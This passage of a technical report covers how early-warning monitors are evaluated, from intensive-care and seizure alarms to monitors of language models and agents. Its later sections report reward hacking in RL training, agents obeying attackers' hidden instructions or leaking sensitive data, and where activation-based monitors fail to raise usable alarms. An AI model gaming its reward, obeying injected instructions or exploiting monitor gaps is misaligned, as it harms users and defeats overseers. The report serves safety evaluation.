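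Precision is low when events are rare, whether we count records or hours. If 20 of 1,000 test records contain an event, a monitor that catches 80% of the events and raises false alarms on 5% of the event-free records will raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Only about 25% of its alarms are correct.

A false-alarm budget per record suits records that end, such as hospital stays or answers from a language model. A pump that runs for years will have a false alarm sooner or later, so for anything that runs continuously it is more useful to count false alarms per unit of time, such as per pump-week.

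### Event recall and alarm precision in intensive care

Hyland and colleagues measured *event recall*, the share of circulatory failures with at least one alarm between eight hours and five minutes beforehand, and *alarm precision*, the share of alarms with a failure in the following eight hours. At the threshold they chose, the system caught 90% of the failures with a precision of 30%, and each patient had an alarm about every 16 hours. That is 1.5 alarms per patient per day, about one of them false. In a full 60-bed unit like the one in Bern, the staff would answer about 90 alarms a day, 63 of them false. Hyland and colleagues consider this alarm rate very low compared with other warning systems in clinical use. They add that precision in practice should be higher, because their test counts an alarm as false when successful treatment follows it.

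A system scores well under this scheme if it detects each event at least once and raises few false alarms. The scheme's main weakness for evaluation at a fixed lead time is that an alarm six minutes before the failure counts as much as one seven hours before. Yèche and colleagues, who use the same measures, note that event recall ignores how early an alarm is, so they also report the time from the first alarm to the event.

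One event can have many true alarms. A patient with an alarm every half hour for eight hours contributes 16 true alarms. If 16 other patients have one false alarm each, alarm precision is 50%, although the monitor was right about only one of the 17 patients. Some researchers prefer event-based measures that go back to Weiss and Hirsh. *Early Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2020) uses such measures for intensive care.

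Counting by time step instead of by event can make an improvement to a model look minor. When Yèche and colleagues changed how they trained a model to predict circulatory failure, AUPRC counted by time step rose from 39.0 to 40.5, while the equivalent measure built from event recall and alarm precision rose from 66.0 to 76.4.

Yèche and colleagues also changed the alarm rule to give near-term risk more weight than equal risk further off. In one task, predicting the collapse of a patient's condition within 24 hours, all their changes together raised event recall at 80% precision from 52.4% to 59.9% and the average lead from 3.4 to 4.0 hours. For a fixed required lead, though, a rule like this should give no extra weight to risks inside the too-late zone.

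### Lead times with the misses included

Researchers often report the average lead time of the correct alarms. *Efficient Novelty Detection Methods for Early Warning of Potential Fatal Diseases* (2022), for example, uses an "average anticipation time" for correctly predicted cases and treats a large value as one sign of a good model. This average leaves out missed events, so a monitor that catches only the easiest events can look best.

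| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, out of 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Lead of each correct alarm | 20 hours | 7 hours |
| Mean lead among caught failures | 20 hours | 7 hours |
| Median lead over all 100 failures | no warning | 7 hours |
| Recall at a required lead of 6 hours | 10% | 80% |

Improving a monitor can even reduce its mean lead time. If monitor A caught another 70 failures seven hours ahead, its mean lead time would fall from 20 hours to 8.6.

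An evaluation should therefore first report *recall at the required lead*, the share of all events with an alarm at least h steps before onset. It should then show the full distribution of lead times as a curve, giving the share of events with an alarm at least one hour ahead, two hours ahead and so on. Missed events stay in the denominator, so the curve starts at the overall recall and cannot rise as the lead time grows. Alarms that came far too early should not count, since otherwise a monitor that always alarms would have a perfect curve. False alarms per unit of time should appear next to the curve.

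Hyland and colleagues report that their system caught 90% of failures overall but 82% more than two hours ahead, so a hospital that needs two hours to respond should expect 82%. The average time from the first alarm to the failure was 2 hours 32 minutes. Together, these figures imply that the alarms raised more than two hours ahead came less than three hours ahead on average. That is surprisingly short for a system that predicts failures up to eight hours ahead, and a reader given only the 82% could easily have assumed longer warnings.

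Lead times are comparable only under the same limit on false alarms. In the 24-hour task, the basic model of Yèche and colleagues detected 66.7% of events with an average lead of 6.2 hours at 60% precision. At 80% precision, it detected 52.4% with an average lead of 3.4 hours.

### The PhysioNet utility score

Some researchers combine timing and false alarms into a single number. The most widely used example is from the 2019 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an open competition in which 104 teams submitted algorithms for predicting sepsis. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the scoring. Each algorithm outputs a yes-or-no prediction for every hour of a patient's stay in intensive care.

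| | Answer "sepsis" | Answer "no sepsis" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient develops sepsis, more than 12 hours before onset | small penalty | nothing |
| Same patient, from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after | reward, largest at 6 hours before | penalty that grows from 6 hours before |
| Patient never develops sepsis | small penalty | nothing |

The organizers add up the points over all hours and patients and rescale the total so that the best possible algorithm scores 1 and an algorithm that never predicts sepsis scores 0.

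The score rewards early warning more directly than AUROC does, and it tests the threshold along with the model. But it also gives credit for alarms at and after onset. If the reward falls at a steady rate from its peak to zero, an alarm in the hour of onset earns a third of the maximum. This credit makes sense if late treatment still helps, but it means the score mixes detection with early warning.

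The score also counts hours rather than alarms. A healthy patient flagged for 48 hours in a row adds 48 penalties, though a nurse might receive only one message. A system with a silencing rule would also do badly, because each silent hour close to onset would count as a miss. The score is therefore better suited to a bedside risk indicator that stays lit than to a pager. The sizes of the rewards and penalties are also judgments, and Reyna and colleagues say a hospital can change them to match its priorities.

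A system that never raises an alarm scores zero, yet seven of the 77 entries examined in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (2020) failed to score above zero on both public datasets.

Ranking the algorithms by AUROC gave nearly the same order at all three hospitals, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Ranking them by utility did so only at the two hospitals that supplied training data (0.95). The order at the third hospital, whose data the teams never saw, was unrelated to either (−0.03 and 0.01). Reyna and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can do well in one hospital and poorly in another. A likely reason is that the algorithms still ranked patients well but their thresholds did not suit the third hospital. If so, a new hospital should reset the threshold on its own validation data before it rejects a model.

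*Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* mentions one team whose utility fell from 0.522 on the public data to 0.364 at the hidden hospital. The same paper reports a utility of 0.89 for its own random forest on data from the two public hospitals, against about 0.43 for the best entry in the competition. Predicting 12 hours ahead instead of six lowered the random forest's score only to 0.88. Its score is about twice the winner's and barely depends on lead time, which is a reason to check the labels and the data split.

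A later contest for sepsis in children used a simpler method, according to Do and colleagues. Each algorithm makes one prediction per patient, at admission, and its score is its recall at a fixed maximum false-alarm rate. This is close to the budget procedure described above, but a single prediction can't show how an algorithm would behave hour by hour.

### What luck would achieve

A monitor that alarms often will catch some events by chance. Random alarms would catch about 7% of seizures with F = 0.15 false alarms an hour and an occurrence period (SOP) of 30 minutes, according to the formula given earlier, P = 1 − e^(−F × SOP).

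Rasheed, Qadir and colleagues (2021), in *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction*, use P to calculate the chance of catching at least n of a patient's N seizures by luck:

p = Σ (from k = n to N) C(N, k) P^k (1 − P)^(N−k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k seizures out of N. With P = 7.2% and five seizures, the chance of catching at least one by luck is 31%, and the chance of catching at least two is 4.5%. So two out of five would just pass the usual 5% test. A patient with a single test seizure can never pass it, because catching that seizure by luck has a chance of 7.2%.

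The results in *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* (Alotaiby, Alshebeili and colleagues, 2017) show why the chance level matters. The method predicted 89% of seizures in 24 patients from the Boston children's hospital recordings, with a horizon of two hours and 0.39 false alarms an hour. By the formula, random alarms at that rate would predict 54% of seizures. The patients would have spent 63% of their normal time waiting for seizures that didn't come, and alarms spread at random over the same share of the time would have caught roughly 63%. The method still did better than chance, but by much less than 89% suggests.

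The average warning came 69 minutes before the seizure, but this lead time is no evidence of skill. Random alarms at 0.39 an hour have an average lead time of 68 minutes for the seizures they happen to catch within two hours.

Alotaiby and colleagues compared their method with two random predictors. One raised alarms at regular intervals and the other at random ones, with the interval set to the patient's average time between seizures. For most patients, this was several times longer than the average of about 2.6 hours between the method's false alarms. The random predictors therefore raised fewer alarms and caught fewer seizures. A fair chance baseline has to raise false alarms at the same rate as the monitor.

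The formula assumes that alarms come independently and at a constant rate, but real alarms cluster, and so do seizures. *Shifted-onset surrogates* avoid this assumption. The tester leaves the alarms where they are, moves each onset to a random time in the event-free part of the record, and recalculates recall. Repeating this many times shows what recall the same alarms would have if they were unrelated to the events. Unlike the placebo test with fake failures, this requires no retraining. It tests only whether alarms fall before real events more often than elsewhere, so it does not detect leaks in training. If failures cluster at certain times of day, the tester should shift the onsets by whole days to keep that pattern.

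The most demanding of these baselines uses only elapsed time. For the pumps, the tester uses the training data to calculate, for each hour since the last service, how often a failure begins in the warning window. The baseline raises an alarm when that frequency exceeds a threshold set with the same budget. If it does as well as the model, the sensors add nothing, and a maintenance calendar would do the same job for less money.

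Hyland and colleagues had reason to try such a baseline. Time since admission was their third most important variable, and recall fell from above 95% in the first eight hours to about 83% after the first day. Their system clearly uses more than elapsed time, since blood lactate and blood pressure ranked higher. But their baseline, a decision tree that used only the three measurements in the definition of circulatory failure, can't show how much of the system's performance came from elapsed time.

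### Seizure samples and seizure alarms

Andrade, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *On the performance of seizure prediction machine learning methods across different databases*, scored the same seizure predictors by sample and by alarm. For each patient, they trained a simple classifier on the earlier seizures and tested it on the later ones. In the sample-based test, they counted every five-second piece of recording as a separate case. In the alarm-based test, an alarm went off only when a moving average of the classifier's output passed 0.7, and no other alarm could follow for the length of the pre-seizure period. The alarm had to come at least ten minutes before the seizure.

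| Recordings | Patients | Sensitivity by sample | Sensitivity by alarm | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European database | 40 | 42% | 13% | 0.36 |
| Boston children's hospital | 6 | 45% | 28% | 0.53 |

Andrade and colleagues then moved the seizure onsets at random 30 times to test which patients' results beat chance. Of the same 46 patients, 45 passed the sample-based test and 6 passed the alarm-based test. At the 5% level, two or three would be expected to pass by chance. Across all 56 patients, including ten whose recordings allowed only the sample-based test, 50 passed that test.

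By the formula, a predictor with 0.36 false alarms an hour and a 30-minute occurrence period would catch about 16% of seizures by luck alone, and the predictors caught 13%. The 16% is only a rough guide, because Andrade and colleagues chose the period separately for each patient, between 10 and 55 minutes. The sample-based results passed easily because there were thousands of pieces per patient. In the European recordings, the classifiers flagged 42% of the pre-seizure pieces and 31% of the others. That gap can look significant with so many pieces, but it's far too small to run an alarm on.

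The low alarm figures partly reflect strict choices. The classifier was simple, and the threshold of 0.7 was conservative. The silence was also ten minutes longer than the occurrence period, so even a device that alarmed at every opportunity would have left ten minutes uncovered after each warning. But other methods tested with alarms on the European database also caught only 16% to 47% of seizures.

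Selective reporting would have hidden all this. In the five European patients for whom the alarms beat chance, they caught 67% of seizures with 0.24 false alarms an hour, which looks respectable. Andrade and colleagues give these figures alongside those for all patients and warn against quoting only the best patients' results.

### Margins of error

The monitor in the 1,000-record test caught 16 of 20 events, so its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. It raised 49 false alarms on the 980 event-free records, a rate of 5%. The interval for that rate is much narrower, about 3.8% to 6.5%, because it is based on many more records.

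When each record holds at most one event, the tester can resample records to get a confidence interval. The program draws 1,000 records at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates recall at the required lead, the false-alarm rate and the lead-time curve. It repeats this several thousand times (Gao uses 5,000), and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When one unit can have several events, the tester resamples whole units, because events in the same unit share causes. Hyland and colleagues found 45,886 episodes of circulatory failure in 11,046 patients, about four each, so an interval that treated the episodes as independent would be too narrow.

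Resampling can't estimate the uncertainty in recall when the monitor catches every failure or none. If it catches five failures out of five, every resample also gives 100% recall, so the interval has zero width. An exact binomial interval for the same result extends down to 48%.

To compare two monitors, the tester should score both on the same resampled records and look at the difference in scores, since a hard set of failures lowers both. The threshold is also uncertain, because another validation sample would have given a slightly different one. The tester can account for this by resampling the validation records too and setting the threshold again each time.

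## Applying the procedure to monitors of language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a monitor can score every token as it appears, much as the pump model scores every hour. The whole procedure works well for the repetition loops that De Negri and colleagues study, because each loop has a beginning, software can act on a warning immediately, and thousands of answers are easy to generate. Their protocol, PREWARN, records where each loop begins, sets the alarm threshold on separate data, and measures the time between each alarm and the start of the loop.

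Three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, each answered 3,630 prompts ten times. Each model has seven or eight billion parameters, and answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. An answer counted as an event if it entered a repeating pattern and stayed in it until that limit. On the main test prompts, this happened in 3% of Apertus's answers, 8% of Llama's and 9% of Mistral's.

### Dating the start of a loop

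De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the first token of the first cycle. An alarm halfway through that cycle therefore counts as late, even though nothing has repeated yet and no reader could have seen the loop. If they had placed the onset at the second cycle, every measured lead would have been one cycle longer. They list this as the first limitation of their lead times.

Only answers that reached the limit needed a label. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each one with its prompt and decided whether the repetition was a failure, since some repetition is legitimate, for example when an answer checks numbered cases one by one. It also quoted the words where each loop began. One of four human reviewers then read each labeled answer in the test data. The reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, but they left the onset unchanged in only 74% of Apertus's loops, 87% of Mistral's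 and 92% of Llama's.

Most corrections were small, but on Apertus 13 of 139 onsets were off by 256 tokens or more, and Claude had placed ten of those 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did. As with sepsis records, an onset marked too late makes every alarm look earlier. The effect was clearest on a small set of Apertus loops from kinds of prompts that were not in the monitor's training data. The median first alarm came 68 tokens before the loop when measured from Claude's onsets, but 33 tokens after it when measured from the reviewers' onsets. On the larger main test set, the correction only cut the median lead from 190 tokens to 172.

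In the human check, the reviewers saw Claude's onset and its reasons before they judged, which probably made them more likely to agree. Only one person read each answer, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would have picked the same token. The reviewers also checked only test data, so the monitors were trained on unchecked onsets.

### Labels and splits

Under the label rule, the required lead is one token and the warning window is 256 tokens, so the last 256 tokens before the onset are positive. For training, De Negri and colleagues also labeled the whole loop positive, since the signs are plain there. This seems to have helped. On Apertus, the monitor trained this way gave its first alarm before the onset in 66% of loops, compared with 54% for a similar monitor whose positive label began at the onset.

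Here, a healthy answer counts as a false alarm if the monitor raises even one alarm anywhere in it, so the tester does not need to pick a control onset for comparison.

A prompt that sends a model into a loop in one answer may well do so in others. De Negri and colleagues therefore kept all ten answers to each prompt in the same set. They used 1,701 prompts for training, 364 for validation and 365 for the main test. They had no reason to split the prompts by date, because the models did not change during the study. They also tested the monitors on another 1,200 prompts about competitive programming and medical reasoning, subjects that did not appear in training.

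### Results at three false-alarm budgets

The main monitor is a *probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers (activations) that the model computes internally for each token. It adds almost no computation, because the model already produces those numbers. De Negri and colleagues allowed at most 5% of the healthy validation answers to raise an alarm. On the main test set, the probes' false-alarm rates were 4.5% to 5.6%.

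Several simpler monitors serve as baselines for the probe. One is the rule from the start of the report, which fires only when an answer hits the length limit. Another raises alarms at random tokens, at a rate chosen to meet the same budget.

| Monitor on Apertus (116 loops) | AUROC | First alarm before onset, share of flagged loops | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-limit rule | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
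| Random alarms | 0.890 | 25% | 985 tokens after |
| Rule that measures repeated phrases | 0.982 | 30% | 148 tokens after |
| Probe | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |

The percentages leave out loops that a monitor never flagged. This doesn't affect the probe's percentages, because it flagged every loop. Random alarms flagged only 32% of loops, so they warned of about 8% of all loops, and the probe's advantage is larger than it appears in the table. Two points on the probe's lead-time curve are also known: 66% of loops had at least one token of warning, and about half had at least 172.

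De Negri and colleagues then showed that AUROC ignores timing. They shuffled a probe's scores among the tokens of each answer. The highest score in each answer stayed the same, so the AUROC and the threshold did too, but the share of flagged loops with an early alarm rose to 95% or more. When they kept only the highest score in each answer, that share fell to 2% or less. No real monitor could do this shuffling, because it would have to move scores from inside the loop back to the start of the answer. The experiment also shows a flaw in the early-alarm share, which counts an alarm at the fifth token of an answer as a good warning of a loop 2,000 tokens later. PREWARN partly addresses this by also reporting how often a monitor flags tokens before the warning window. A stricter test would count a first alarm only if it fell inside the window.

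The budget matters as much as the probe. The next table gives the share of flagged loops with an early alarm and the median first alarm relative to the onset.

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43%, 38 tokens after | 18%, 250 after | 8%, 300 after |
| 5% | 66%, 172 tokens before | 59%, 137 before | 26%, 108 after |
| 10% | 75%, 253 tokens before | 72%, 368 before | 38%, 57 after |

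At a 1% budget, the median alarm comes too late on all three models. On Mistral it comes too late at every budget, although at 5% the probe eventually flags 99% of the loops, so there it works as a detector. De Negri and colleagues suggest that Mistral's activations may hold little sign of a loop before it starts. Mistral's loops also start earlier, which leaves less text before them in which a sign could appear. The length-limit rule always fires at the last token, so its median delay gives the median onset, which is near token 410 on Mistral, 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama.

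False alarms may still outnumber timely warnings. Of 1,000 Apertus answers, about 32 will loop. At the 5% budget, the probe flags 21 of them in time and wrongly flags about 54 healthy answers. Software that cut off every flagged answer would lose two or three healthy answers for each loop it prevented. At the 1% budget, there would be about 14 false alarms and 13 timely warnings. Some of the false alarms are answers that loop for a while and then end by themselves, which count as healthy.

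A more elaborate probe adds small trainable parts to a copy of the model and needs a second pass through part of the network. On Apertus it flagged 52% of the last 256 tokens before a loop, compared with 19% for the simple probe. But it gave early alarms for 70% of loops, only slightly more than the simple probe's 66%. Many of its extra flags came in answers that already had an early alarm, or long before the loop began.

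### How much comes from length

Looping answers run to the length limit and healthy ones mostly don't, so length helps any monitor tell them apart, even one that can't detect loops. Random alarms reach an AUROC of 0.89 from length alone. The formula for pure noise given earlier, m / (m + n), would give that value if looping answers were about eight times as long as healthy ones.

The probe may also rely on length. On Apertus and Llama the loop usually starts after a healthy answer would have ended, and De Negri and colleagues found that the probes flag healthy answers more often as those answers get longer. They acknowledge that some of the flags may reflect length. On Apertus, the elaborate probe flagged tokens long before a loop more often than it flagged healthy answers at any of their first 2,048 tokens, which suggests that it also detects something other than length. On Llama, it flagged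 long healthy answers as often as tokens long before a loop.

The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, a monitor that raises an alarm when an answer passes a fixed length, say 1,500 tokens, chosen to meet the same budget. The length-limit rule waits until the end, so it gives no early warning. A rule with an earlier cut-off would warn of some loops, and the probe's advantage over it would be the part of the probe's performance that length can't explain.

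On the prompts from new subjects, the simple probe gave fewer early alarms: 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Its false-alarm rate on these prompts was 0.3%, well below the 5% limit, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. With a threshold set on healthy answers from those subjects, the probe would fire earlier and might recover some of the lost early alarms. The elaborate probe warned of all 24 new Apertus loops, but 23 of them came from the programming prompts.

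The published margins also understate the uncertainty, because they only measure how much results vary when the probe is retrained. That margin is about one percentage point for Apertus's 66%, but with 116 loops the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 74%, and it would be wider if many loops came from the same few prompts. De Negri and colleagues add that they did not test whether the probes flag repetition the user asked for as a loop, and that they chose their training method using only loops. A monitor for false claims or harmful content might need a different method.

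### When does an agent's run go wrong?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its failures are harder to date than loops, and researchers have defined both the event and the lead time differently. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a run will end in failure. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts that an agent will break a safety rule. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how early an agent's uncertainty shows that its final answer will be wrong.

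| Work | Event | How it measures earliness |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The finished run fails its task | Share of the run left after the alarm |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | A fixed set of rules marks a violation | Steps from the alarm to the violation |
| Li and colleagues | The final answer is wrong | AUROC at each tenth of the run |

PrefixGuard was trained on about 43,600 recorded runs from four sets of agent tasks, with no labels showing where a run went wrong. The training label at each step is positive if the run fails and has at most H steps left, so the onset is in effect the last step. In one example, an agent is trying to repair a customer's picture messaging. The alarm comes at step 13 and the run fails at step 20, a lead of seven steps. But the alarm was a warning only if it came before the mistake that caused the failure. If that mistake was at step 8, the alarm came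 five steps late. Measuring from the end of the run has the same effect as logging every pump failure late, by a delay that varies from run to run.

Another of their cases has a clearer onset. A customer of an online shop asked for an exchange and a return, and preferred exchanging a pair of boots to returning them if the shop could not do both. The agent processed a return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. Any alarm after that step would be too late to prevent the failure, but would still count as early if it came before the end of the run.

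Huang and colleagues count a missed failure as a lead of zero, so a monitor can't score well by catching only easy cases. The results still depend heavily on H. On a set of customer-service tasks, the monitor trained with H = 3 flagged 99.7% of failed runs, with an average lead of 17% of the run, about two and a half steps. With no limit on H, the monitor flagged 88%, with an average lead of 55%. On web-browsing tasks, the H = 3 monitor flagged 51%, with an average lead of about a third of a step. A simpler method from the analysis of computer logs flagged every failed run on three of the four sets of tasks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left.

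The false-alarm budget was 10% of successful runs. On the customer-service tasks, the monitor exceeded it at every setting of H, with average rates from 10.8% to 13.1%. In a separate check of 265 successful shop runs, 21 broke a stated rule, such as changing an order whose status no longer allowed it. A warning about one of these violations would still count as a false alarm.

The split is more worrying because Huang and colleagues made sure that every task in the test data also appeared in training. One set has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, nearly 400 per task, so the monitor could learn which tasks usually fail. A baseline that uses only each task's failure rate in the training data would show how much of the result comes from this. Huang and colleagues say that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

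### Warnings 3.7 steps ahead

Dhodapkar and Pishori define a violation with rules, so they can identify the step at which it occurs. An agent commits a violation when it has read sensitive data and then irreversibly sends something over the network. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They used 285 training runs to estimate how often agents move from one risk level to the next, and the monitor raises an alarm when the estimated chance of a violation within the next few steps passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs.

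Those are good figures for a monitor that takes less than a microsecond per step, but the violations are spread very unevenly across the four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Fixing code | 67 | 2 |

The monitor receives the kind of task as an input. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at its first step would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). Dhodapkar and Pishori divided the runs to keep about the same mix in the test set. The rule would therefore score almost exactly what the monitor scored there, and it would warn earlier. So the published result gives little evidence that tracking the agent's steps adds anything to knowing the kind of task. Testing the monitor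 only on the data-handling runs, one in five of which stayed safe, would be more informative.

The event is also defined broadly. Sending an email after reading sensitive data counts as a violation, even if the agent removed the private details from the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. They ran each of 40 tasks five to ten times and do not mention keeping the runs of one task together when they split the data, so the test set probably includes tasks that were also in the training set.

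### Why nobody knows that a run is half finished

Li and colleagues had agents based on five open models answer hard research questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. They also calculated measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to their own words. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run none reached 0.70.

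They trace this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of the runs contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it later drops poorly predicts whether its final answer is correct. Confidence predicted correctness much better after the last change of direction. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less, AUROC at the halfway point was higher, ranging from 0.66 to 0.78.

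A live monitor can't use "halfway" or "90%" because the length of a run is unknown until it ends. An agent at step 10 may be halfway through a run of 20 steps or an eighth of the way through a run of 80. The last change of direction is also known only afterwards. Comparing runs at the same share of their length therefore uses information from the future, much like placing a control onset at the same fraction of a record. A live version of the test would compare all the runs still going at each step. The early signals would probably still be weak, but a live monitor could not follow the advice to wait until 80% or 90% of the run is done.

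At the halfway point, the monitor does only slightly better than flagging every run. If it predicts failure whenever confidence is below 90, it catches 96% of the failures with a precision of 64%. Flagging every run would catch all the failures with a precision of 62%, because 62% of runs failed.

Li and colleagues conclude that it is better to let the agent finish and restart it if its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway. The policy is sensible for research questions, where a failed run wastes only time and computing. It would not suit the email example, because a restart doesn't unsend the message. Irreversible actions still require an early warning.

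### Good rankings without a usable alarm

The agent monitors that Gao tested give early warnings in a strict sense. In one benchmark, the agent reads a document or message containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Immediately afterward, before the agent acts, the monitor scores the model's activations and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attack.

One version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 when each attempt counted separately. But with the threshold set to keep false alarms to 5% per case, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once. This is partly because Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt set one off. As with flagged hours, the chance of a false alarm grows with repetition, from 5% for one attempt to 40% over ten independent attempts. A threshold that keeps the rate at 5% per case must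 therefore be much stricter than one that keeps it at 5% per attempt, and hardly any real attack scored high enough to reach it.

The main version of the monitor did somewhat better at a 10% budget, catching 53% of the cases, but its false-alarm rate was 18.7%. If the test cases had been like the calibration cases, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%.

On a second benchmark, with agents that work in a business web application, the AUROC was 0.87, but the monitor never raised an alarm. The calibration data had only 23 independent kinds of task without a failure, too few for Gao's rule to set a threshold even at a 10% budget. Gao therefore reports that the data can't support an alarm, rather than listing a false-alarm rate of 0%, which would be misleading.

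Choosing a monitor by AUROC can also select the wrong one. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught at the 10% false-alarm budget rose from 78% to 81%. The same approach failed at a 5% budget, where the share fell from 72% to 57%, so the test illustrates the problem but does not yet provide a remedy.

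Reading activations may be useful despite these results. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised the share of requests it caught at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. The hidden-instruction test covered only one small model and one kind of attack, and its 38 cases were two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. But no monitor met Gao's conditions for a valid alarm in any of the four settings.

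### Warnings while a model is training

Some warnings concern a model that is still being trained. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Each time step is a training step, and the event occurs when reward hacking becomes common across the training run. The crew would respond by stopping the run, repairing the tests or going back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

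Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write code against incomplete tests that a program could trick. At regular points in training, they gave the model a finished solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how to get past the tests. Other models scored the replies. In the main run, scores on these questions rose one after another before the model frequently gamed the tests, and high scores while gaming was still rare predicted more gaming later.

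The tester again has to choose when the event began. The share of solutions that passed a complete set of tests peaked near step 100 and then fell from 49% to 12%, while gaming rose over the last sixty steps to about 65% of solutions. The onset could be the peak, the first clear rise in gaming or the point where gaming became the norm, and the same signal would have a different lead time in each case.

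Many quantities rise steadily during training, so many would rise before gaming in a run that ends in gaming. We need runs in which gaming never takes over to distinguish signals that predict gaming from those that only track training time. Beigi and colleagues included training with repaired tests and with random rewards, which can serve this purpose. They also found that switching to an honest reward stopped the gaming but left the scores high, and that gaming came back quickly once the flawed reward returned. An alarm during the honest phase would count as false, even though the risk was real.

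For one of their signals, they read the abilities from the model's activations using a direction calculated at one reference point in training and applied to every other point. If the reference point comes after gaming has begun, that direction would not have been available earlier in the same run. The signal would then be a fair warning only if the direction came from a previous run.

Each training run counts as one independent unit here, rather than each saved copy or answer, because all the copies from one run share the same history. Beigi and colleagues trained seven models, so even if a signal had preceded gaming in all seven, a 95% interval for its recall would still have a lower limit of 59%.

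Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected far more runs, 325 in all, using about 9,000 GPU hours. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers game the reward. Because runs with identical settings reached onset at different steps, they predict a distribution of onsets. They do this before training starts, which gives the longest possible lead. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model, used it to forecast eight new training set-ups for a larger one, and ran each set-up ten times to check. The forecast of the median onset was off by 11% on average. An estimate from five real runs of the same set-up was off by 24%, because five runs are too few to estimate the median accurately when onsets vary so much.

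An onset defined as half of answers gaming the reward comes late for anyone who wants to prevent gaming. An alarm raised when 30% of answers already game the reward would count as a warning, though the behavior is well established by then. Deng and colleagues also assign an onset at the last training step to runs that never reach one half, which makes the safest set-ups look riskier than they are. Treating those runs as censored would avoid this.
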